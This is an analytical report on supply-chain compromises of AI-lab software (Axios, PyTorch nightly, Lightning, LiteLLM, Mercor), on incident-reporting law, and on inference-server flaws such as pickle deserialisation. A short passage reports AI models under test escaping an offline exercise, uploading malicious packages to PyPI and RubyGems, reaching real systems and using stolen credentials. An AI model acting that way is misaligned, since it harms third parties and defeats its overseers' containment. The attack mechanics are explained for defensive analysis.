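Pinning or a release-age delay would not have prevented the Mixpanel leak, since OpenAI had not installed a bad package. The exposure depended on what data OpenAI had chosen to send to Mixpanel. This is the only one of the three incidents in which OpenAI reported a leak of its users' personal data. The malicious packages ran inside OpenAI's own environment and could have done far more damage, but as far as OpenAI could tell, they took only credentials.

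Hosted services can also hold much more sensitive material. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Notion AI*, describes two intrusions in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In the second, the attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. The exposed data included customers' models and datasets, and users' conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, a workplace app. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers had seen only artificial test data. Six days later it confirmed that they had also had access to another dataset, in which Notion found real conversations.

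Fireworks had also said on 9 October that it had no evidence of access to models, datasets or conversations. That may have been correct at the time, because the second intrusion came two weeks later and it is not public which intrusion exposed which data. Its assurance to Notion in November is a clearer example of an early finding that proved incomplete.

### What other labs have disclosed

Anthropic does not appear to have reported a malicious package in its own systems, but the Axios attack put some of its customers at risk. The Hacker News warned that people who installed or updated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, through npm on 31 March might have received the infected library as a transitive dependency. It is unclear whether Google, Meta or xAI has made any comparable disclosure.

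It would be a mistake to infer that these labs escaped. OpenAI had to ask Mac users to update their apps after both attacks, and Mistral had to tell customers which versions to remove, so neither company could have fixed the problem quietly. A lab that found the same malware on an internal build machine, and had nothing to ask of its users, would have much less reason to publish. (Nor does OpenAI seem to have had another such case over the summer. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists nine posts from 4 August to 30 September 2026, and none of the titles announces a malicious package.)

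### What the law requires labs to report

The American laws written for frontier AI would not have required anyone to report any of these incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model.

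OpenAI and Mistral reported neither stolen weights nor injuries. Even if the malicious Axios release had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, California's rule on weights would not have required a report unless somebody was hurt as a result. This limit was deliberate, as the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments lists a change that limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". A collapse in the lab's value would not have made the theft reportable either, because the definition of catastrophic risk does not count a loss of equity value as property damage, according to the California State Assembly.

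New York's RAISE Act, which IRMI says takes effect on 1 January 2027, has shorter deadlines. Developers must report within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But according to Wikiwand's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this law also requires developers to report access to weights only if it results in death or injury, so the shorter deadlines would make no difference to a case like OpenAI's or Mistral's.

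The European Union's rules go further than California's in some respects. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, defined mainly as those that harm people, critical infrastructure, property or fundamental rights. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, such as the theft of its weights, within five days. A theft of weights that injured nobody could therefore be reportable in Europe but not in California. Losing a few credentials from a code repository probably would not be reportable under either the Act or the code. Data protection law could separately apply to a case like Mixpanel's, since names and email addresses are personal data.

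The Cyber Resilience Act, a more general European law that covers software products of all kinds, comes closest to addressing these cases. It includes a duty to report severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, but that duty was set to start in September 2026, after both attacks. Reportable incidents include those that could lead to malicious code running on users' machines. Mistral's PyPI release fits that description, although lawyers might argue over whether a free client package counts as a product. The exposure of OpenAI's signing keys could also have qualified if a thief had been able to use them.

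## Compromised packages in the training stack

Axios and TanStack are general tools for web developers, and they reached OpenAI and Mistral because AI companies also write web software. Attackers have also tampered with packages used to train models. These packages are more likely to run on machines that hold weights or training data, so a malicious release could do more damage. In the best-documented cases, though, the malware targeted credentials, small files or computing power.

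### PyTorch's nightly builds in December 2022

PyTorch, one of the most popular toolkits for building and training neural networks, publishes a "nightly" build, an experimental version made automatically from the latest code. People who installed the nightly build between 25 and 30 December 2022 could have received malware with it, according to Ducklin's article *PyTorch*, written for the security company Sophos.

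An attacker compromised installations of PyTorch's nightly build without breaking into PyTorch itself. The build depended on torchtriton, a package PyTorch distributed from its own download site. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and pip, the standard installer for Python packages, installed that one instead.

Dependency confusion can happen when an installer looks for packages in more than one place. Suppose a company keeps an internal package in a private store, and its installer also checks a public registry. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name in the public registry, the installer may fetch that one instead. The engineer running the installer has entered the right name and sees nothing unusual.

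The fake torchtriton copied details of the computer and its users, environment variables, the private keys developers use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 small files from the user's home directory. Users of the stable version of PyTorch were not affected, but Ducklin pointed out that the people who install nightly builds include developers of PyTorch itself and of applications that use it. Some of them could probably log in to their companies' build and production servers.

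The malware took only files smaller than 100 kilobytes, so the 1,000 files came to less than 100 megabytes. The published weights of Grok-1 are more than 3,000 times that size. The thief would have had to use the stolen keys to log in somewhere and copy a model that large separately.

PyTorch renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and put a dummy package on PyPI, according to iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack*. It also asked PyPI for ownership of the old name, torchtriton. From 08:38 UTC on 30 December, anyone who requested torchtriton from PyPI received an empty package. This ended the attack, but PyTorch could not change how pip chose between sources, so other projects that distributed packages outside PyPI still had to protect their own package names.

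The number of victims is unknown. iTnews quoted an estimate from the security company Snyk that torchtriton had just over 2,700 downloads a week, but download counts include automated systems and repeat installations. According to Wiz (2022), the person who uploaded the package later said they had no malicious intent and had deleted all the collected data. Outsiders can't verify the deletion, so anyone affected still had to replace their keys.

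### PyTorch Lightning in April 2026

PyTorch Lightning is an open-source framework, built on PyTorch, that simplifies training and deploying models. On 30 April 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, of its main package, lightning. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, an analysis for the security company Safety, reports that the package is usually downloaded over 11 million times a month, or about 15,000 times an hour.

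PyPI quarantined both versions "within hours", according to Costa. The maintainers' advisory gives no times, so the exact exposure window is uncertain. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* puts the gap between the two releases at 13 minutes, while Costa puts it at roughly an hour. In the second version, 2.6.3, the attacker had removed messages that could have made the malware easier to notice, which Costa took as a sign that a person was making changes by hand.

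The malware ran as soon as a program loaded the library. Sonatype found that the malware looked for keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services, GitHub credentials, and secrets in local files and environment settings. It was also designed to use stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) adds that it searched browsers for saved credentials and let the attackers run their own commands on an infected machine. Those commands are the more serious danger to a training system, because an attacker could use them to explore the system and take actions that the malware's author had not planned.

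The observed damage was much smaller than the download figures might suggest. Microsoft, whose security software detected and blocked the malware, said that activity "remains limited to a small number of devices", in a statement that Paganini quoted on 6 May. Microsoft could see only the machines that report to it, and it was still investigating signals from containers (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run). Training jobs often run in containers, so the early count may have missed some of the machines that matter most here.

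OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the maintainers' advisory, last updated on 12 May. By then, the maintainers had confirmed that the two versions contained malicious code that appeared to harvest credentials, and had replaced all the internal credentials connected with their release process. They were still investigating how the attacker got in.

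Outside researchers learned a little more by comparing the packages with earlier releases. Lightning normally publishes three related packages within seconds of each other. This time only one appeared, built with different tool versions, and GitHub had no matching release. Costa concluded that the attacker had probably bypassed the normal release process and used valid publishing credentials. Snyk thought the simplest explanation was a stolen long-lived token, a password-like key that lets software publish to PyPI. This is plausible, but Costa cautioned that the traces could not show whether the credentials came from a leaked token, a hijacked account or a compromised workstation.

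The attacker's choice of version number may have helped. Snyk reported that version 2.6.2 had been missing from PyPI for six weeks, and that a user had complained about it on 20 April. A package with that number appeared ten days later, and developers who had been waiting for it had little reason to be suspicious.

After a community member reported the malware on the project's GitHub page, an outside researcher opened a second report to escalate it. An account associated with the project closed the second report within about a minute and replied with a mocking meme. Costa considered this consistent with an attacker controlling the account, although nobody has publicly confirmed it. A project's own discussion page may therefore be an unreliable source of news about a compromise.

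Another problem is that the official OSV entry lists the affected package as pytorch-lightning. Costa found that the attacker had published only lightning, and that pytorch-lightning never received either version. Automated scanners treat the two as different packages, so a company that relied on this entry alone could have searched all its machines for the wrong one.

Attackers compromised Lightning five weeks after the first of two attacks that year on the gateway LiteLLM. Lightning was one of several projects they compromised that spring. Some reports attributed the Lightning attack to TeamPCP, which later offered Mistral's code for sale, based on claims posted under the group's name. Costa noted that nobody had verified those claims and avoided naming a culprit.

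### Ultralytics and PyTorch's build system

Ultralytics, a Python package for training and running computer-vision models, had suffered a cruder attack in December 2024. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey et al., 2024) reports that four malicious releases between 4 and 7 December installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's processors to earn money for the attacker. The releases were available for more than 12 hours in total.

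PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. In the first, the attacker tampered with the project's build pipeline so that its normal release process published the malicious code. In the second, the attacker used a PyPI token that the project had never revoked, possibly left over from an older way of publishing. Someone who updated promptly to escape the first pair of malicious versions could have installed one of the second pair.

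Machines with many expensive processors are well suited to cryptocurrency mining. Attackers have also mined without a malicious package, on clusters that owners had left open to the internet while running Ray, which distributes Python work across machines. The direct loss is computing time and electricity. But an attacker who can install a miner could usually have installed something worse, so the owner still has to replace the credentials on the machine.

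PyTorch, a much more widely used project, could have been compromised in the same period. In August 2023, security researchers told Meta they had found a way to take over parts of PyTorch's build system. According to the summary of their conference talk listed by TheTVDB (2024), they could have added code directly to the main version of PyTorch, uploaded malicious releases and tampered with related projects. One of the researchers, Stawinski, wrote that a stealthier attacker could have hidden code in one of PyTorch's other repositories (quoted in SecurityWeek).

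Meta told the researchers two months later that it considered the problem mitigated, and eventually paid them $5,000. They published their report in January 2024. Wiz (2024) classifies the case as research followed by responsible disclosure, so it is evidence of what could happen. A malicious official release could have reached anyone doing a routine PyTorch update, far more people than the fake torchtriton package, which affected those who had installed an experimental build over the holidays.

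### Packages uploaded by labs' own test agents

In 2026, AI models under test at the labs also uploaded malicious packages to public registries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude Mythos 5 put one on PyPI during a security exercise that should have had no internet access. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic first described the incident as closer to an operational failure, but later judged the model's behaviour misaligned. The other case, which involved the Ruby language's registry, RubyGems, is more disputed. RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days in May because of a flood of packages, and The Hacker News (2026) reported then that the attacker was unknown.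 In September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, wrote that they "believe these were authored by internal OpenAI agents", citing public evidence that included hundreds of package names containing "oai". Willison (2026), writing under the same title, was more persuaded by similarities to earlier activity on public wikis that OpenAI had confirmed was its agents' work. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems, but for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information, according to The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026). Kitts and colleagues maintain that the agents also tried to steal users' keys, though they do not know whether any attempt succeeded.

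### From stolen keys to model weights

Whether a malicious training package could harm a frontier model depends partly on which labs use it and for what. xAI and Cohere have both described training with JAX, so a compromised release of PyTorch might not have affected their largest training runs at the time. Frontier labs also write much of their own training code. If their researchers use Lightning, they probably use it more often for small experiments than for flagship models.

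A compromised package on a machine used for small experiments can expose a lab's large models, because the machine may hold keys to the shared storage where the lab keeps its checkpoints. An attacker would have to recognise such a key among everything the malware had collected, then copy out hundreds of gigabytes before anyone noticed. A key that gave access only to one researcher's test data would be of little use.

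An attacker with write access or control of the training job could also alter the model. Crude damage would probably show up as a crash or a sudden drop in performance. A subtle change would be harder to spot, but to make one the attacker would need to understand how the lab's code and data fit together.

Ducklin's account of the nightly builds, the Lightning maintainers' advisory and PyPI's analysis of Ultralytics mention no stolen weights or altered training runs.

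These three accounts don't mention any such harm, but that is fairly weak evidence that none occurred. The maintainers of a package can examine the malicious release, but they can't see what an attacker later did with a key stolen from someone else's machine. A victim may not know either, because copying a file leaves the original in place. And a lab that discovered a theft of weights might not have to report it.

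A lab's own investigation would be better evidence of what a malicious package could do inside a training cluster, but the one OpenAI reported after the TanStack attack concerned malware on two employees' devices, so it provides little such evidence.

Criminals can profit from stolen cloud keys and mined cryptocurrency whoever the victim is, so they have reason to write malware that targets everyone. Only a few companies have model weights worth the effort of stealing. The nightly malware skipped large files, and the Ultralytics miner did not need them. These attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well a lab's defences would stop someone who specifically wanted its models.

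Saved copies of a malicious release can remain after the registry removes it, as Mistral warned its customers. Engineers often install all of a job's software into a container image, a saved template from which they start many machines. An image built before 30 April would not have fetched the malicious Lightning releases that day. But an image built while they were available would keep the malware, and every machine started from it would run the malware whenever a job loaded the library. This could continue for weeks, even if the releases were available for only a few hours.

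The Lightning maintainers told affected users to replace their credentials, rebuild their systems from a clean state, review their logs and go back to version 2.6.1. They gave no advice about models that had been training while the malware was present. This omission hardly matters for most users, since the malware targeted their credentials and they can train a small model again. A lab with a large model would have a harder decision if it could not rule out tampering from its logs. It could return to a checkpoint saved before the infection and repeat the work, perhaps at great expense, or keep a model whose training it could not fully account for.

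## The two LiteLLM compromises and the Mercor breach

On 24 March 2026, five weeks before the Lightning attack, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to AI models. In October an attacker compromised the project again by a different route. LiteLLM published the causes of both compromises, so outsiders can see how the defences it adopted after the first performed in the second.

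### What a gateway holds

A company that uses models from several AI providers has to handle a different request format, set of keys and bill for each. LiteLLM lets programs call more than 100 model services in a single format, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum. It comes as a Python library that a program loads and as a proxy server that a whole company can share. pepy.tech's *litellm* page recorded 114 million downloads of the package in the 30 days to early December 2026.

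Suppose a company's 500 employees use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Without a gateway, copies of the company's keys to those services end up on laptops and in dozens of programs. A gateway stores the three providers' keys in its database and issues employees keys that work only on the gateway. The company can then cut off an employee or cap a team's spending without changing anything at the providers. This is good practice, but anyone who takes over the gateway can use all three accounts.

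Companies also often use the gateway to log the questions and answers that pass through it. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM dealt with a logging bug that could copy users' keys into spending records and monitoring systems, where other staff could read them. Shriki (2026) reported in *Off Guard* that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login.

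A key to a lab's API lets a thief send requests to a model at the owner's expense, but it does not give access to the model's weights. The direct victims of a compromised gateway are therefore mostly the labs' customers, who lose money and perhaps the privacy of their conversations.

It is unclear whether any frontier lab runs LiteLLM in production. The labs' accounts of their serving stacks, described earlier, do not mention it, and a lab that serves its own models has less need for a gateway to other companies' models. LiteLLM was selected for a programme in which the security firm Trail of Bits, in partnership with OpenAI, looks for flaws in open-source software, but this does not show that OpenAI uses it. A lab's researchers could still install the library to compare their model with its rivals, or receive it as a transitive dependency of an agent framework.

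### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities and that many projects run automatically in their build pipelines. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group TeamPCP took over an automated account used by Trivy's developers and published a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March. The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags of the GitHub action that runs Trivy, so any workflow that used one of those floating tags would have run the attackers' code. OpenAI's signing workflow was still relying on a floating tag when it downloaded Axios twelve days later.

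LiteLLM's build pipeline installed the scanner Trivy without pinning it to a version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names two other weaknesses that made this mistake much worse. Every step of the pipeline ran in the same environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. Trivy could therefore read those credentials as well as the code it scanned.

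According to Integrity360, TeamPCP used a stolen PyPI token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. It uploaded both directly to PyPI, so a developer who reviewed LiteLLM's source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys and secrets in environment settings.

The attackers put the malware in the gateway's server code in version 1.82.7. In 1.82.8 they added another way for it to start, but a mistake in that addition made the malware launch copies of itself exponentially. Trend Micro described production systems with processors at full load and containers running out of memory. At 11:48, researchers at FutureSearch, whose own system had crashed, traced the problem to LiteLLM. The attackers then flooded the public report with spam and used maintainers' hijacked accounts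 to close it. Somebody did much the same to a report about Lightning in April. Nothing in LiteLLM's release process had raised an alarm, so less disruptive malware could have gone undetected for much longer.

Datadog Security Labs traced the campaign from Trivy through npm packages and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM, and then to a Python package for making telephone calls, which it reached on 27 March.

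### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

Published accounts disagree about how long the March versions were available.

| Source | Time available after 10:39 UTC | Implied end |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | about 11:19 |
| Daniel Hnyk, quoted by Willison | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 |
| Red Sky Alliance | about 3 hours | about 13:38 |

The shorter figures are hard to believe. If LiteLLM's were right, the registry would have blocked the packages almost half an hour before FutureSearch found anything wrong with them. PyPI (2026) says it received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to quarantine the package. PyPI imposed the quarantine, so it was in the best position to time it. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, which appears to repeat an account by the security company Snyk, gives a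 figure that differs from PyPI's by about 27 minutes, which matters little.

LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice to users than in its headline figure, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected. The team and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00.

Estimates of how many copies were downloaded depend on the length of the window. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, taken from PyPI's public data. PyPI put the normal rate at around 1,700 installations a minute and estimated that 40 to 50% of them fetched the newest version. Over PyPI's 152-minute window, that would come to between 100,000 and 130,000 downloads, more than twice Hnyk's count. Because of repeat installations, neither number shows how many organisations were affected.

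Many users installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. Hnyk found 2,337 such packages, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed. LiteLLM's official container image, which pinned its dependencies, was not affected.

### What the figure of 2,500 organisations counts

In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed more than 2,500 organisations. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) presents this as fact in its headline, but its summary says only that the releases "may have exposed" the organisations' credentials.

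CloudSEK's count of 2,500 organisations came from analysing about 434,000 files of stolen material, not from asking the organisations whether they had been breached. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that another company, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of 433,909 files and attributed material in it to 2,488 corporate domains. The figures are so close that both companies were probably looking at the same files, in which case Hudson Rock's count is more a check on CloudSEK's arithmetic than independent evidence of the damage.

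A company could be counted in the estimate because its name or web domain appeared in a file copied from a build machine. The file might contain a working key to the company's cloud account, an expired key, or no key. Even if the key worked, that is not evidence that anyone used it. The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out victims whose files ended up elsewhere or did not identify their owner.

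The archive included 118,829 "dumps" from build machines, an average of 48 for each of Hudson Rock's domains. One busy pipeline can produce many dumps, so the number of separate pipelines was presumably much smaller than the "hundreds of thousands of CI/CD pipelines" mentioned in Ofonagoro's summary. Some of the dumps may have come through Trivy rather than LiteLLM, because the same group was using Trivy to steal credentials from build pipelines that month.

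The 2,500 figure is therefore best read as the number of organisations that had good reason to replace their credentials, not as a count of breaches.

### A key left active from May to October

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate, and rebuilt its release process. On 27 May, one of its developers published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose changes to code.

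Someone quickly noticed that the keys were exposed. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) recounts that the team overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key, which still worked 136 days later. Removing a published key from view does not help much, because anyone may already have copied it.

The platform needed access to GitHub so that its agents could submit code. For this it held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although LiteLLM could have given it a separate account with permission only to submit code. On 10 October the attacker logged in to the platform with the old master key, took the token and gained an owner's control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but that check doesn't apply to tokens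 of this type.

Over the next eleven days, the attacker changed code in internal repositories to extract the secrets stored there through LiteLLM's automated workflows. They also obtained the tokens of two engineers who maintained the project and got into several other internal systems, where they looked mainly for keys to AI models.

LiteLLM kept its release process in a repository with strict rules about who could approve changes. The attacker tried to make the release process fetch the package from a malicious source but could not get the change approved. They then used the owner's token to turn the rules off.

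Normally, an authorised engineer started each LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office approved it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish fixes more often, letting any engineer start a release and any other approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it, as *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported.

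Relaxing the rule probably did not change the outcome. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker relax or remove the rule without help. Requiring approval from a physical device offers little protection if someone can remove the requirement remotely. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens because doing so left fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

### Version 1.107.0

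LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that the release came from that pipeline, which was running the attacker's instructions.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reported that the malware also installed a backdoor, so an operator who replaced every stolen key but did not clean the machine could have lost the new ones too. It also targeted the model providers' keys in the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), which suggests that the attacker had considered what a gateway stores.

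LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC. PyPI froze it at 13:23, after it had been available for about an hour and three quarters. Unlike in March, the official container images were infected, including those under general labels such as "latest", which many operators use to receive the newest version automatically. The images stayed up until 14:20 because it was early morning in California and the team had to wake the people who could remove them. Customers of LiteLLM's separate enterprise registry were not affected.

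Martin reported that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying to use stolen Amazon credentials roughly three hours after PyPI froze the package, so an operator who waited until the next morning to change the keys would have been too late. Wiz recognised the pattern as "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

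At the time of the Korean forum's post, LiteLLM thought the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server that was exposed to the internet, but it had not determined how they first got in. On 23 October, Wang's analysis replaced that account with the one about the key from May. LiteLLM left its earlier statements online, marked as superseded, which helps anyone judging how far to trust a company's findings from the first two days.

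### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM's repairs addressed the March attack quite well, and TeamPCP could have stolen much less with another malicious scanner. LiteLLM separated its tests, security scans and release steps so that a malicious scanner could no longer read the publishing credentials. It began replacing permanent PyPI tokens with short-lived ones that PyPI issues only to an approved workflow. It also pinned the tools in its GitHub workflows, planned a release-age delay, and started signing its container images.

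In October, the attacker had the authority to control what the official pipeline published, so they did not need a publishing credential. The pipeline obtained its own short-lived credential and signed the result as usual. All of these measures made it harder to release LiteLLM without using the pipeline, but they could not distinguish the organisation's owner from someone holding the owner's token.

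The two attacks do have a common cause, which is that software with a narrow job had access to credentials with very broad powers. The scanner could reach the publishing tokens, and the agent platform could act as the organisation's owner. LiteLLM had fixed this inside its release process, and its first stated principle for the new pipeline was "Limit what each package can access". But the agent platform was an experiment outside that process, and apparently nobody applied the principle to it.

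Two ordinary precautions would have done more than the new pipeline. Revoking the master key in May would have closed this route. Giving the agents a restricted account would have limited what the attacker could do with the key, although the attacker might still have managed to submit malicious code for review. Both precautions take little effort, and LiteLLM had already identified revoking the key as necessary.

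Better monitoring might also have helped. The attacker had to switch off the strict rules protecting the release repository, a conspicuous change because an owner rarely does that to a company's most sensitive repository. An alert sent to somebody other than the owner could have given LiteLLM a chance to stop the release. Wang mentions no such alert, and the company learned of the problem more than an hour after publication.

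LiteLLM later wrote a separate post on why its earlier hardening had failed. From 15 November it also stopped signing releases with a stored key, which left one less secret to steal from its systems. The change would not have stopped the October attacker, who got a signature without stealing the key.

Neither attack seems to have driven many users away. Trend Micro put LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day in March, and pepy.tech's figure for the month to early December averages about 3.8 million a day. Replacing a gateway means changing every program that sends requests through it, so many companies may have decided that switching was more work than the risk justified.

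### Mercor and the labs' training data

The March compromise also affected Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A breach like this can harm a lab that has never installed LiteLLM. To order training data, a lab has to tell the supplier what it wants, and the supplier may keep the instructions, the criteria for grading answers and the finished examples. A competitor who obtained these could learn what the lab was trying to teach its next model.

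Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of the company's data. Mercor's confirmation does not verify that figure or show what the data contained, and Lapsus$, like TeamPCP with Mistral's code, had a reason to exaggerate.

Four terabytes is more than 12 times the size of Grok-1's published weights. If the claim is accurate, someone probably used stolen credentials to copy the files in a separate step, as a thief of model weights would have to. Copying that much data would take about nine hours at one gigabit per second. Removing the malicious versions from PyPI would not have stopped the copying, but replacing the credentials or limiting outgoing data might have.

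The malware in LiteLLM was TeamPCP's, and how Lapsus$ became involved is also unproven. Criminal groups sell and share stolen credentials, so Lapsus$ could have obtained a key from TeamPCP. It could equally have breached Mercor independently.

Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, so a compromised scanner two steps removed from Mercor had interrupted a frontier lab's supply of training data. The pause does not show that anyone had stolen Meta's data, because a customer would sensibly stop sending material to a supplier until it knew whether the intruders had gone.

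## Flaws found in serving, caching and training software

A dependency can be dangerous even if nobody has tampered with it. Security researchers have audited code, scanned the internet for exposed servers and tested live services, and have found serious vulnerabilities in the software that serves and trains AI models. Their work covers many programs that no lab has mentioned in an incident report.

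### A flaw copied between inference servers

A large model usually runs on several processors at once, so an inference server is often a group of processes that send each other messages. In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring running software, read the code of Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building on its Llama models. They found that it accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, and loaded them in a way that could run code hidden inside. Anyone able to connect could have taken over the machine.

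Oligo later found almost the same code in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source inference servers. It also found the pattern in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max server, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. It called the pattern ShadowMQ and published the findings together in November 2025.

Copied code explains part of the spread of these flaws. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News (2025) traced all the flaws to Meta's code, but Oligo's examples of copying go back only to vLLM, so Meta, vLLM and NVIDIA may have made the same mistake independently.

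Copied code is hard to track as a dependency. If SGLang had installed vLLM as a package, a scanner could have checked vLLM's version against a list of known vulnerabilities, and an update would have brought in the fix. A copied file has no version number and isn't listed as a dependency, so somebody has to edit it by hand to apply the fix.

Meta fixed Llama Stack in October 2024. The fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM came in May 2025, and Modular's came in June. vLLM's fix switched the default to a newer engine without the flaw, which would not have helped operators who chose to stay on the old one. When Oligo published its report, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete. SGLang's GitHub page listed xAI among its adopters, but the listing doesn't show what xAI used it for or whether outsiders could connect to it.

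Oligo also scanned the internet and found thousands of exposed connections that used ZeroMQ, the messaging library involved. It said some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The connections were not all necessarily vulnerable, because ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI and a program can use it safely. Oligo recorded demonstrations in which it took over TensorRT-LLM and Max, but it reported no real attacks that used ShadowMQ.

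The Hacker News gives two severity scores for Meta's original flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Such scores depend partly on how the scorer expects people to deploy the software, and that assumption matters a great deal for a flaw that requires a connection to an internal port.

### Why loading data can run code

A program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as a list of prompts or a table of settings. To send an object to another process or save it to disk, the program has to convert it into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialisation. The program that reads the bytes then rebuilds the object, which is called deserialisation.

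Some formats, such as JSON, can represent only plain data like text, numbers and lists. Python's built-in format, pickle, can save almost any Python object because it stores instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include function calls. A program that loads a pickled message follows those instructions, so the sender can make it run code of their choice. This is how pickle is designed to work, and Python's documentation warns against loading pickled data from untrusted sources.

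AI code passes complicated objects around, and engineers keep using pickle because it can handle them in one line. Whether that line is safe depends on who can send messages to the program, which is not visible in the code. Suppose an engineer writes a server for a single machine, where only the server's own processes can send it messages. A colleague later spreads the model over several machines, and the same messages start to cross a network. The risky line has not changed, so a reviewer looking only at the new code might not notice it.

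Oligo also blames the pressure to make AI software fast, documentation that rarely mentions the danger of convenience functions, and coding assistants that repeat common examples. Model files can have the same problem because older formats for storing weights rely on pickle, so opening a model from an unknown source can run code that someone put in the file.

The repairs to the inference servers were not equally strong. Meta and Modular switched to other message formats, which removes the danger regardless of how an operator sets up the network. NVIDIA's server now uses a secret shared between its own processes to reject messages from anyone else, but this would not stop an attacker who had already compromised one of those processes and could read the secret.

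### Memory errors and overload in Triton and vLLM

Triton, another open-source inference server from NVIDIA, runs models built with different frameworks. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a minor information leak in the part of Triton that runs Python code. An attacker who combined this leak with two other flaws might have gained complete control of the server without logging in.

Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws in May 2025, and they became public in August. In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, Wiz said an attacker could use them to steal models, expose sensitive data, manipulate a model's responses and move deeper into the network.

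CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, found no exploitation of the main flaw, according to the public record at GCVE (2025). But it made that assessment about two hours after the record appeared, so the assessment gives almost no information about what attackers did after reading the details.

Some other flaws in inference servers seem more useful for overloading a server than for stealing anything from it. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, the security firm's list of flaws in open-source projects, includes several in vLLM. In one, a request's settings could make tiny images expand before vLLM checked the length of the prompt. In another, a user could bypass the limit on the number of video frames.

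### Ray clusters open to the internet

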